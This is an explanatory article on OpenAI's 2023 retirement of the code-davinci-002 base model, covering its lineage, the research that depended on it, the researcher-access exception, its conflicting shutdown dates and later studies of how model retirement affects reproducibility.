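# OpenAI's 2023 retirement of code-davinci-002 and the response from researchers

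## What was code-davinci-002, and why did researchers depend on it?

code-davinci-002 was a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. Outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's API, the interface through which they send text to a model that runs on the company's own computers. OpenAI offered it for writing computer code. Researchers soon used it for much else, including experiments on arithmetic, on reading comprehension and on how training changes a model's behavior. When OpenAI gave three days' notice in March 2023 that it would shut the model off, many of them objected, and their reasons had a good deal to do with the kind of model it was.

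### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Most developers then train the base model further to follow requests, usually with human examples or ratings, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model.

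If a user types "Write a short poem about rain," an instruction-tuned model writes a poem. A base model might write one too, but it might just as plausibly continue with "Use at least two similes and hand it in on Friday," because sentences like the prompt often appear in school worksheets. To get a poem reliably, the user has to start a document in which a poem would come next, for instance by supplying a title and a first line, or a few finished poems.

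OpenAI's page for a later base model, *davinci-002*, describes such models as "not trained with instruction following". In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far this applied to davinci, the largest of OpenAI's original GPT-3 models. When prompts ended in the word "Answer", davinci gave usable replies on many of their datasets. When they deleted that word, the share of replies they could interpret fell severely on most of the datasets they tried. With three worked examples in the prompt, davinci could do tasks it had otherwise failed, such as labeling parts of speech. Researchers call this in-context learning.

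### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The davinci version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2021 the company produced Codex by training GPT models further on source code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the first Codex models, which had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The team collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories and filtered them down to 159 gigabytes.

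code-davinci-002 followed in 2022 under the same Codex label. Ye and colleagues, working from OpenAI's documentation, describe it as a descendant of GPT-3 whose training data combined natural language with billions of lines of public code. They drew the link from GPT-3 as a dashed line in their family tree, because OpenAI had not explained how the training of the two differed. The later steps are better documented. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second.

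| Model | Starting point | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci | none | trained it to continue text |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3, by an undisclosed route | trained it to continue text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | tuned it on human-written examples and highly rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | added RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | optimized it for chat |

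For most of 2022, people outside OpenAI could not see this lineage and generally assumed text-davinci-002 was another GPT-3 model. OpenAI made the name GPT-3.5 public only toward the end of the year, on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". It has since taken the page down, but a copy survives in a web archive.

The late disclosure helps explain why two descriptions of code-davinci-002 circulate. OpenAI's own table of models, which a blog reposted as *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes it as "optimized for code-completion tasks". The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, likewise called it a variant of GPT-3 tuned for code. The pseudonymous researcher janus, in the online discussion *Impressions from base GPT-4*, called it "the GPT-3.5 base model". Both descriptions are right, because training on code is still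 training to continue text, and a model trained on plenty of code remains a base model if it has had no instruction tuning. The "code" in its name reflected the use OpenAI intended, but the models OpenAI built on it were mostly for other purposes.

### Why so many experiments ran on it

Code-davinci-002 was free to use. When OpenAI launched Codex in 2021, it promised free use for an initial period, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Codex, an API for translating natural language into code*, and that period never ended. In its shutdown email, which a customer pasted into the developer forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the company still described Codex as a "free limited beta". Willison thought the price was partly why people used a code model for so many other purposes.

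It also accepted prompts of up to 8,001 tokens (very roughly 6,000 English words), about twice the limit of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Researchers teach a base model a task by putting examples in the prompt, so the higher limit let them use more examples.

Code-davinci-002 was also good at ordinary language. Ye and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 21 datasets. With no examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 came first on reading comprehension and two kinds of sentiment analysis, while text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo led on other tasks. With three examples, it judged the opinions in a set of laptop reviews with 97% accuracy, against 91% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 86% for text-davinci-003. These figures are rough, because the team ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples per dataset and gpt-3.5-turbo on all of them. Still, they found that text-davinci-002 was often no better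 than code-davinci-002, the base model it came from, and sometimes worse, especially when the prompt contained examples. OpenAI's researchers called such losses the "alignment tax".

The best-known results from the model concern prompting, which means getting better answers by changing only the input. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked solutions so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. They had the model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. One of their examples involves a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Asked once for the distance between the stops, Google's PaLM model gave 40 miles. Two of the sampled solutions reached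 the correct answer, 25 miles, by different methods. Wrong solutions tend to give different answers from one another, so a vote filters many of them out.

Voting raised code-davinci-002's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 60.1% to 78.0%, a high score for 2022. The best earlier result that the team listed was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with special training and a separate model to check its answers. In the same table, the earlier code-davinci-001, given the same worked examples, scored 14.6% before voting and 23.4% after. Voting helped both models, but a researcher who switched from one to the other could get very different scores.

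Wang and most of the team worked at Google, and two of the four model families in the paper were Google systems that nobody outside the company could run. To make up for that, the team included the two Codex models, writing that "Codex is currently free so anyone can reproduce the results." That sentence remained in the revision of March 2023, the month of the shutdown. The price mattered especially for this method because generating 40 solutions per problem cost 40 times as much as generating one, and the team averaged its results over ten runs.

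It was unclear at the time why a code model reasoned well about questions unrelated to code. Yao Fu and Tushar Khot speculated in 2022 that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between OpenAI's -001 and -002 models. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had changed too much else between the two generations. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) later trained their own models to study the effect of code, and found that it made performance more variable across tasks and improved it on the upper quarter of them.

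Outside research, Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich edited a book of the model's poems, *I Am Code* (2023). Its publisher, Hachette Australia, gave the model its own author page, titled *code-davinci-002*.

### What alignment researchers wanted from it

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, wanted to know how tuning changes a language model. To find out, they needed to compare the same model before and after tuning. code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 were such a pair, though hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew it at first.

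The best-known attempt therefore began by comparing the wrong pair of models. janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the same short prompts to text-davinci-002 and the old davinci, and published the results in November 2022 as *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means a drastic bias toward particular outputs. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer and it is up to the individual to decide, while davinci's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

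janus tested whether tuning had merely made the output less random by raising the temperature, an API setting that controls randomness. A moderate increase changed little, and a large one made the text incoherent without first restoring the base model's variety. Editing the reply about bugs halfway through did not help much either, since the text usually returned to nearly the same ending.

janus had blamed RLHF for all this and had put it in the title. Eleven days after publication came a correction: OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The company's model index later gave the actual method, ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs to which human raters had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. janus had by then discussed the supposed effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the premise. The observations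 survived, but they were now evidence about a different kind of training.

Using davinci as the baseline was also a problem, because any difference between it and text-davinci-002 could come from the tuning or from other changes OpenAI made between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. janus conceded in a footnote that code-davinci-002 was more likely to be text-davinci-002's base model, but added that code-davinci-002's random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's. This suggests that the tuning caused the difference, at least for random numbers.

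Conjecture published a second post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, on 20 March 2023. It also used davinci as the baseline at first, but the author added code-davinci-002 after a reader pointed out the mistake. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF, did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the author found no consistent tendency for the base model to be the most varied of the three, although text-davinci-002 did collapse on the two prompts that came from janus. One commenter objected that measuring variety one token at a time was the wrong test, because a model whose stories all end at a wedding party can still vary its wording a great deal. Four prompts about random numbers could not have settled the question. The comparison now had the right baseline, but OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 from general use that same week.

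### Why GPT-3.5 Turbo was not equivalent

OpenAI advised Codex customers to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was reasonable advice for plain code generation. One developer in the thread *Who is still using Codex?* reported that early tests had gone fairly well, and that example requests and replies could go into the chat format much as they had gone into a prompt. Others in the thread listed what they would lose. Turbo accepted only 4,096 tokens, and one user's prompts ran to more than 5,000. It had no insert mode, which code editors need to fill a gap between two passages. It also took input as messages in a conversation, so users could no longer give it a bare document to continue.

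Researchers also lost access to token probabilities. The older interface could return the probabilities of the most likely alternatives for each token, and both Conjecture posts relied on those numbers. At the time, the chat interface returned only text. In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, the writer gwern missed using the probabilities to generate many continuations and keep those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Self-consistency did not need them. Wang and colleagues had tried weighting each vote by its probability, and with PaLM the best weighting scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted count.

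Researchers could shorten their prompts and rewrite them as messages, but no prompt could undo a chat model's tuning. text-davinci-003 was closer in form, with the old interface and an insert mode, and a participant in a Twitter thread started by jkronand (2023), who had been writing a tutorial on the GSM8K prompting papers, thought it "probably pretty close". But OpenAI charged for it, at ten times the price of Turbo, and it was also a tuned model. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged the GPT-3.5 models not comparable with Codex and in some settings worse.

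The original davinci stayed on the API until January 2024, so OpenAI's customers still had a base model, but it was older and weaker, and no GPT-3.5 model was built directly on it. OpenAI had not given the public access to the base version of GPT-4. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* concluded that the most powerful publicly available base model was now Meta's LLaMA, which was circulating only because someone had leaked it.

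## What did OpenAI announce, and what access did researchers keep?

On Monday 20 March 2023, six days after launching GPT-4, OpenAI emailed customers of its Codex models that it would shut the models off that Thursday. After complaints, it promised to keep code-davinci-002 running for researchers, and the model stayed on the API for another nine months. But very few people seem to have gotten access, and the published dates for the model's shutdown conflict.

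### The email

In the email, preserved in *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI named four models: code-davinci-002, its predecessor code-davinci-001, and the smaller code-cushman-001 and code-cushman-002. All customers would have to switch to a different model, and OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it called the most cost-effective model in the GPT-3.5 family. The email did not mention researchers or make an exception for them.

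OpenAI said it was retiring Codex because its newest GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding and because dropping Codex would let the company "increase our investment in our latest and most capable models". Both reasons are believable. Codex was free to use, but a large model needs expensive computers to run. However, OpenAI gave no figures for cost or usage, and neither reason explains why everyone had to stop using the models by Thursday.

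### First reactions

On the forum, a developer whose company still used Codex in a live product wanted more time. Another had been fine-tuning curie, an older OpenAI model, and wondered what would happen to that project if OpenAI withdrew fine-tuning a few months later. That developer joined the waiting list for Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. One of the calmer users thought the Codex change was similar to an earlier one, when OpenAI replaced five embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting) with a single model that did as well or better.

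Later in 2023, OpenAI released two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to replace the original GPT-3 ones. This doesn't fit very well with one user's suspicion that OpenAI meant to end plain text completion altogether so that it could put more guardrails around what customers did.

Outside the forum, Willison called the decision "a major strategic misstep". He thought the three days' notice was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on, just as competition from other companies and open-source models was increasing. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quoted a similar complaint from Kevin Fischer, who found it risky to build on OpenAI's models when the company had hinted at further retirements without giving dates.

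jkronand had a more specific problem. The tutorial on GSM8K prompting papers was already in a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code), ready for public release once finished, and all of it called code-davinci-002. jkronand first announced that the model had five days left, then corrected this to three, and guessed that plenty of academics with half-finished papers "just got an early deadline".

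The replies were mixed. One person had little sympathy for anyone who had built academic work on a closed commercial service. Another saw a real problem for archiving and citation but warned against putting too much effort into studying one model's behavior when better models kept coming out. When someone suggested moving to a newer model, jkronand pointed out that a study comparing prompting techniques needs to keep the model fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better score came from the prompt or the model.

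### OpenAI's defense

Logan Kilpatrick, who represented OpenAI to developers, replied that users should have known what kind of access they had. "To be clear, Codex was free and in a limited beta," he wrote in a post that The Decoder quoted, adding that it had had heavy rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer could send) from the start. He said Codex was not one of the company's "actual widely available models" and that he would try to add a glossary of such terms to the documentation.

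He was right about the facts. When a forum user asked early on what Codex would cost after the trial period, OpenAI answered that access was free "at the moment" and that it had no future prices to share. Users could see from this that the arrangement was temporary, but they could reasonably expect OpenAI to start charging for access rather than withdraw it. By March 2023 the beta had also lasted more than a year and a half, long enough for people to start treating it as a normal service.

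Three days was very little notice, even though a company owes less notice to people who pay nothing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave six months' notice in June 2022 that it would close several old endpoints, the API addresses to which customers' programs send requests. Many of those customers were paying, so the cases differ, but the earlier closure shows that OpenAI already knew how to retire something slowly.

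Kilpatrick's distinction between Codex and the widely available models accurately described how OpenAI sold its products, but it held up less well for research. OpenAI had built paid models on top of code-davinci-002, so anyone studying how it had tuned them also needed code-davinci-002, which was free.

### What OpenAI offered researchers instead

Within days, OpenAI made an exception for researchers. Kilpatrick posted a notice, preserved with jkronand's thread, that the company would "continue to support Codex access via our Researcher Access Program", which researchers could apply to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers.

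Altman wrote about one model, but Kilpatrick wrote about Codex in general. The exception for researchers probably covered only code-davinci-002, because the other three Codex models do not appear again after March 2023 in OpenAI's list of retirements.

The terms of researcher access were vague. A user who started a forum thread about Altman's tweet noted that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by "researchers". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in AI Snake Oil that researchers had to fill in a form, that OpenAI decided whom to approve, and that approved researchers would have the model only "for a limited period of time", with no end date given. Nobody outside the company knew how long an application would take or how many OpenAI would accept. Researchers with half-finished papers therefore had to apply without knowing whether the model would still be available when they were ready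 to run their experiments.

An old version of the form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, is still online, but it is undated and may not be the one people filled in that March. In this version, OpenAI asked applicants for their research questions, study design, timeline, budget and the number of people who would need access. It also asked which of the "models available for researchers", if any, they wanted, which suggests that the program once included models the public could not use. OpenAI said it would reply only to the applicants it selected.

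That same week, Altman also offered researchers access to the GPT-4 base model for testing and benchmarking. In principle, this was more valuable than the access they had just lost, because the model was much newer and stronger than code-davinci-002 and was not available to the public. Researchers could not use it to repeat old experiments, but it would have let alignment researchers compare a leading model before and after tuning.

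### Who got access

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people applied for access to code-davinci-002 or how many it approved. The available evidence comes from individuals.

The editors of *I Am Code*, the book of the model's poems, were three days from their copyediting deadline when they heard the news. They added a postscript saying they had applied for access and hoped to work with the model again. In 2024, the writer gwern concluded that they had not gotten access. He added that very few people seemed to have received it "despite Altman's public promise". As far as he could find out, janus and perhaps two others had it, and some more people used the model through them.

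Gwern was referring to the promise about code-davinci-002, although he was writing in a discussion about the GPT-4 base model. He had just quoted the postscript, where the editors describe Altman's compromise over code-davinci-002, and his remark about access follows directly from their application.

His count of three is rough. It includes only the people he could find out about, and university researchers who used the model quietly would have had no particular reason to tell him, so the true number could be much higher. Still, nobody seems to have published evidence of wide access, and because OpenAI didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, there would be few records of refusals.

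Another applicant, Madie, asked on OpenAI's forum in August 2023 whether others had experience with the program. Madie had applied in early May for a project on sentiment, had heard nothing, and could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected the application or not processed it. Madie did not name the model, so the post is evidence of how the program treated applicants in 2023, but not specifically those seeking code-davinci-002.

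Someone did offer the indirect route that gwern described, in an online post inviting AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply for proxied use of code-davinci-002. Proxy users send their prompts to the model through somebody else's approved account, so they don't need OpenAI's approval themselves. The post is undated, but its author lists davinci-002 as publicly available, so it was written after OpenAI released that model in August 2023. The author recommended using code-davinci-002 with janus's Loom, a tool that generates several continuations of a text and arranges them in a tree, so the user can prune the poor branches and extend the good ones.

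It is unclear how many people used the proxy or whether OpenAI had agreed to it. It would have suited someone exploring the model by hand, but it was an unreliable basis for a published experiment. Anyone checking the results would have had to ask the same private individuals for access, and OpenAI could have closed the account at any time.

OpenAI also kept part of its promise about the GPT-4 base model. janus used it and wrote detailed impressions, including comparisons with code-davinci-002, but at the time of writing was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any of its outputs. Another participant in the same discussion described access as very selective. A friend who worked at OpenAI showed some of the model's writing to Simon Rich, one of the editors of *I Am Code*. This access helped a few people form opinions about base models, but other researchers could not check those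 opinions against the outputs.

### When the model actually shut down

OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 twice on its *Deprecations* page, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gave a third date. The dates differ because each ended access for a different group of users.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
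| 20 March 2023 | OpenAI announced the retirement of the four Codex models |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI's listed shutdown date, which became the end of general access |
| 2 June 2023 | OpenAI reported and fixed an outage of code-davinci-002 |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI announced a new shutdown date, and Microsoft stopped new Azure deployments |
| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI's final shutdown date |
| 14 June 2024 | Microsoft's retirement date for existing Azure deployments |

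The clearest evidence that the model was still running after March is *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), a notice on OpenAI's public status page. OpenAI reported that the model had stopped working for 15 minutes on the afternoon of 2 June, ten weeks after the listed shutdown, and had then recovered. The company did not say who was using the model, but it evidently still ran it and thought its users worth informing.

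OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model is no longer accessible. By that definition, code-davinci-002 shut down on 4 January 2024, and the March 2023 date is accurate only for customers outside the researcher program. OpenAI has never corrected the March entry to mention this exception, although it has since edited the entry to recommend GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the replacement.

In the July entry, OpenAI listed code-davinci-002 in a table headed "Base GPT models", alongside the original davinci and three smaller GPT-3 models. It recommended its new base models as replacements for those four, but for code-davinci-002 it recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-tuned model. That was little use to a researcher who had applied to the program to get a base model. The new base model davinci-002 would have been a closer replacement.

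Azure customers could use code-davinci-002 for longer. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it among the models closed to new deployments on 6 July 2023, which implies that Azure customers could still set up new deployments more than three months after OpenAI had closed the model to its own general customers. Anyone who had set one up by the July cutoff could keep using it until 14 June 2024, when Microsoft planned to stop returning valid responses. A researcher with an Azure account could therefore have kept using the model for over a year without applying to OpenAI's program, though few of those who complained in March seem to have known about this option.

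OpenAI appears never to have published a fuller account of its decision than the email, and its entry for the Codex models is a table with no explanation. It set the January date as part of a general retirement of older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, this time with just under six months' notice. Outsiders can only guess whether the main reason in March was the cost of running a free model, a shortage of computers after the launch of GPT-4, or a wish to maintain fewer products.

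### The Researcher Access Program today

In 2023, the Researcher Access Program gave approved researchers access to code-davinci-002 after the general public had lost it. The program still exists, but it now offers up to $1,000 in API credits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* page. Researchers can spend the credits within 12 months on any of OpenAI's publicly available models, but not on retired ones.

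OpenAI closed applications to its Researcher Access Program for a time and reopened them on 3 February 2025 "after making updates", without saying what it had changed. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* is now clearer about who is eligible: people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organization, and nonprofits that conduct research. OpenAI also emails applicants once it has reviewed their proposals, an improvement on the silence Madie described. But it reviews proposals only four times a year, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits, so someone who applies just after a review can wait about four months before starting work.

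## How much research could no longer be repeated?

Nobody has counted how many papers depended on code-davinci-002. The usual figure, about a hundred, comes from a keyword search done the week of the shutdown. Later attempts to rerun published experiments suggest that retiring a model harms research, but that missing code and poor records prevent more replications than retirement does.

### Why the exact model matters

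Kapoor and Narayanan made the fullest case against the shutdown in AI Snake Oil. They argued that small changes in a model can greatly change the results people get from it, so anyone checking an experiment needs the exact model it used. Suppose a paper reports that a new way of prompting code-davinci-002 raised its score by ten points, and another team tries the same prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and finds no gain. The paper may have been wrong, perhaps because of a scoring error or a lucky run, or the prompts may have worked on the old model but not on the new one. The team can find out by repeating the experiment on the old model while it is still running, but once it is gone, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, there is "no way to know" which explanation is right.

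They did not expect research on newer models to be any easier to repeat. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 regularly, and at the time it kept each snapshot (a fixed, dated version) for only three months, less time than many papers spend in peer review.

Their argument is about reproducibility, which means others can get the same result with the same method and the same model. Researchers also care about replicability, which means a finding holds up when others test it with different materials, such as another model. Shutting down a model rules out full reproduction, but replication remains possible. If other teams found that the prompts in the example above helped ten other models, the original claim would be more believable, but nobody could confirm the ten points.

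Some checks also remain possible if the researchers saved the model's outputs. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022), which relied partly on Codex, includes a warning that free access might not last, and the team published its code and the outputs to keep the work reproducible. Other researchers can still recompute the scores from those outputs and look for mistakes, but they can't generate new outputs to see whether the original scores were due to chance, or try the same prompts on a new problem.

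### Where the figure of a hundred papers comes from

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that about a hundred papers had used Codex, and a paragraph later that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible. A footnote explained their count. They had searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and found 96 computer science papers from after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They thought 96 was probably too low, because the search left out papers published elsewhere and papers still being written.

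The count also covered only abstracts, which often do not name the model. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run entirely on code-davinci-002, but its abstract refers only to large language models in general. The abstract of *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) names code-davinci-002 but does not use the word Codex. Both papers appeared after the count, but the search could have missed earlier ones for the same reasons.

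A paper that names Codex did not necessarily depend on code-davinci-002, which was only one of the Codex models. It might mention Codex only as background, or include it in a comparison of several models that would hold up without it. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined 108,514 papers that cited one of 62 language models and classified only 22,504 of them, about a fifth, as using the model in their research. The share must be much higher among papers that name a model in the abstract, but it is unlikely to be 100%. Blankvoort later wrote in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had "adopted" Codex, but a search of abstracts could not establish that.

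The true number is probably above 96, because papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract likely outnumber those that named it there without using it. But nobody seems to have gone through the papers to check.

### What happened when researchers tried to rerun old experiments

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to rerun published experiments with language models. They started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The researchers partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

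The team ran each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500, and calculated the range covering the middle 95% of the results. If a published figure fell outside that range, they judged it unlikely to be reproducible. They did not ask the original researchers for help. They admitted that their work was somewhere between reproduction and replication, because they used the original code but often had to run it on a different version of the model.

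One of the five was a study by Ahmed and colleagues on getting a model to summarize code. Their baseline method put similar pieces of code and their summaries into the prompt as examples. Their new method, ASAP, added three kinds of automatically generated information about the code. Angermeir and colleagues could not rerun most of the study, including the experiments on how much each kind of information helped, because it used code-davinci-002. Of the three models in the study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo was still available. Ahmed and colleagues had not recorded which snapshot they used, so Angermeir's team chose a later one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

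| Programming language | Published ASAP score | Middle 95% of reruns | ASAP compared with the baseline in the reruns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 17.0 | 19.0 to 19.6 | slightly better |
| Python | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 | worse |
| PHP | 20.0 | 16.6 to 17.0 | worse |

All three published scores fell outside the range. More seriously, ASAP now did worse than the baseline in two of the three languages, Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer snapshot needed different prompts. They may be right, but they also had to guess how to switch ASAP on, because the instructions were missing, and install older versions of some libraries. Kapoor and Narayanan described a very similar situation. The original result may have been wrong, the model may have changed, or the rerun may have differed in some other way, and nobody can go back to code-davinci-002, which produced most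 of the evidence, to check.

The largest gap between reported and rerun results, however, involved GPT-4, which OpenAI had not retired. Pan and colleagues had reported that 79.9% of their translations from Python into other programming languages succeeded, but in 15 reruns the average never rose above 56%. Pan's team had not recorded which snapshot of GPT-4 it used either, so the cause is just as unclear.

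Model retirement was only one of many obstacles to repeating the research. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to recover. Eight did not properly identify the model. Among the 18 papers that had looked promising, six had missing files, six had problems with library versions and five had faults in the code. Angermeir and colleagues write that retired models affected "at least four" of the 18, although their table lists five. The table lists another problem for four of those five, so they would have been hard to rerun even if OpenAI had kept the models.

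The team could sometimes repair a script or find an old library, but it could not restore a retired model. Retirement was the only obstacle it found that was specific to commercial language models. Missing files and broken code were problems in software research long before these models existed. The proportions may well differ in other fields, since the study covered two conferences and reran only work that used OpenAI's models.

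### When the model changes during a project

LIBRO, a program built by Kang and colleagues, gives a language model a bug report and asks it to write a test that exposes the bug. It then runs the tests and ranks the most promising ones. Their first paper on LIBRO used code-davinci-002, and they wrote that the shutdown had made that paper difficult to reproduce. When they tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, the March 2023 snapshot produced working tests for 164 bugs in a standard collection, compared with 173 for code-davinci-002. The June snapshot produced working tests for only 72.

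The June snapshot's total was low because it wrote whole test files instead of single tests, and LIBRO could not process them. Anyone who saw only those totals might have missed this fairly trivial cause and concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse, or that LIBRO didn't really work. After the team moved the examples to another part of the prompt and stressed that it wanted single tests, the total rose to 168.

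This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about small changes, since a different output format cut the score by more than half. But it also suggests that "no way to know" is a little too strong, because Kang and colleagues found the cause by reading the model's outputs. Having results from both snapshots made this easier, and it would have been much harder if the older snapshot had been gone and its outputs had not been saved.

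Nguyen and colleagues nearly lost access to code-davinci-002 in the middle of a controlled experiment, for which they recruited students from March to July 2023. They asked 120 students at three American institutions, who had each completed one programming course, to describe small programs in English. A web page sent each description to the model and told the student whether the resulting code worked, and the student could then revise the description. A forced change of model would have split the students between two models, and the team wrote that the shutdown "would have seriously compromised our results".

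The researchers managed to use code-davinci-002 throughout their study, though they do not say whether they got it through OpenAI's researcher program. For most of their analysis, they also ran the students' descriptions on StarCoder, an open-weights model, because running each one 200 times on Codex would have cost too much. They published their data, so others can still repeat much of that analysis.

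Model retirements still disrupt research. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) considered ten models and analyzed five. It excluded three of the other five, OpenAI's o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, because the companies had retired them before or during the study. Other researchers had already used o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to study political bias, so the team also lost a chance to compare results.

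### Do findings survive a change of model?

One counterargument is that a result that holds for only one model may not matter much. A prompting technique that works only on code-davinci-002 has little practical use now, even if the original paper was right. Researchers can still use other models to show that a technique works widely.

LIBRO works reasonably well with other models, although its scores depend on which one is used. Kang and colleagues tried it with 15 models, 11 of them open-source. The best open-source model, StarCoder, wrote working tests for about 70% as many bugs as code-davinci-002. On a set of 31 recent bugs, which were probably not in any model's training data, it wrote working tests for about 90% as many.

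Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, ran a similar check after OpenAI announced that it would retire the original GPT-3 models. They tested whether general statements in a model's training data affect its behavior when the examples in that data point the other way. In one experiment, they trained davinci on short profiles of teachers in which, for example, 80% of the European teachers were men. They added statements that nearly all teachers in one European country were women. They measured how far such statements shifted the model's predictions for that country, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 0.69 means the odds doubled.

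In experiments that did not involve code-davinci-002, Meinke and Evans measured an effect of 0.69 (±0.24) with davinci and 0.46 (±0.39) with its replacement, davinci-002. When they added further statements that agreed with the examples, the figures were 0.78 (±0.27) and 0.35 (±0.40), and the last of these ranges includes zero. They concluded that the two models behave similarly, which seems fair for the direction of the effect. But they used only four training runs for each figure, and the ranges are too wide to tell whether the effect is as large in the new model or much smaller. They also found the effect in two of Meta's Llama 2 models, which is better evidence that it is general.

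The reply works less well for research about a particular model, such as the studies of OpenAI's tuning, because experiments on another company's base model would answer a different question. Replication on a new model is also a poor way to catch errors in a specific paper, because a wrong result can look like a correct one that didn't carry over. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the related argument that what researchers can infer from a model depends on how much they know about it, yet they often use closed models without examining that choice.

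### How common the problem is now

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how exposed medical research is to model retirement. They collected abstracts of original research from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, covering 2022 to March 2026, and used a snapshot of GPT-4o to identify the language models that researchers had applied. Two people checked its output for 50 papers and found it about 96% accurate. The team kept the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting a paper once for each model it used. They then looked up when each provider had retired its models or planned to.

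In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Only 2.9% of the mentions involved a model that was already gone at publication, so other researchers could have rerun most of these experiments for some time after publication. Some of the 42% depends on retirement schedules that companies may change. GPT-4o, the second most common model, had no announced retirement date, so none of its roughly 1,300 mentions count toward the 42%.

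Wolfrath and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have rerun these studies if the model had still been available. Judging by Angermeir and colleagues' results, missing code would have stopped many attempts anyway. Some models were retired before papers that used them came out. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

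Researchers are also switching models faster. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use in research stays above half its peak, not the time until its provider shuts it down. The study used a language model to separate papers that used a model from those that only cited it, then fitted a curve to each model's yearly totals. Among the 57 models with a clear peak, lifespan fell by 23% for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan.

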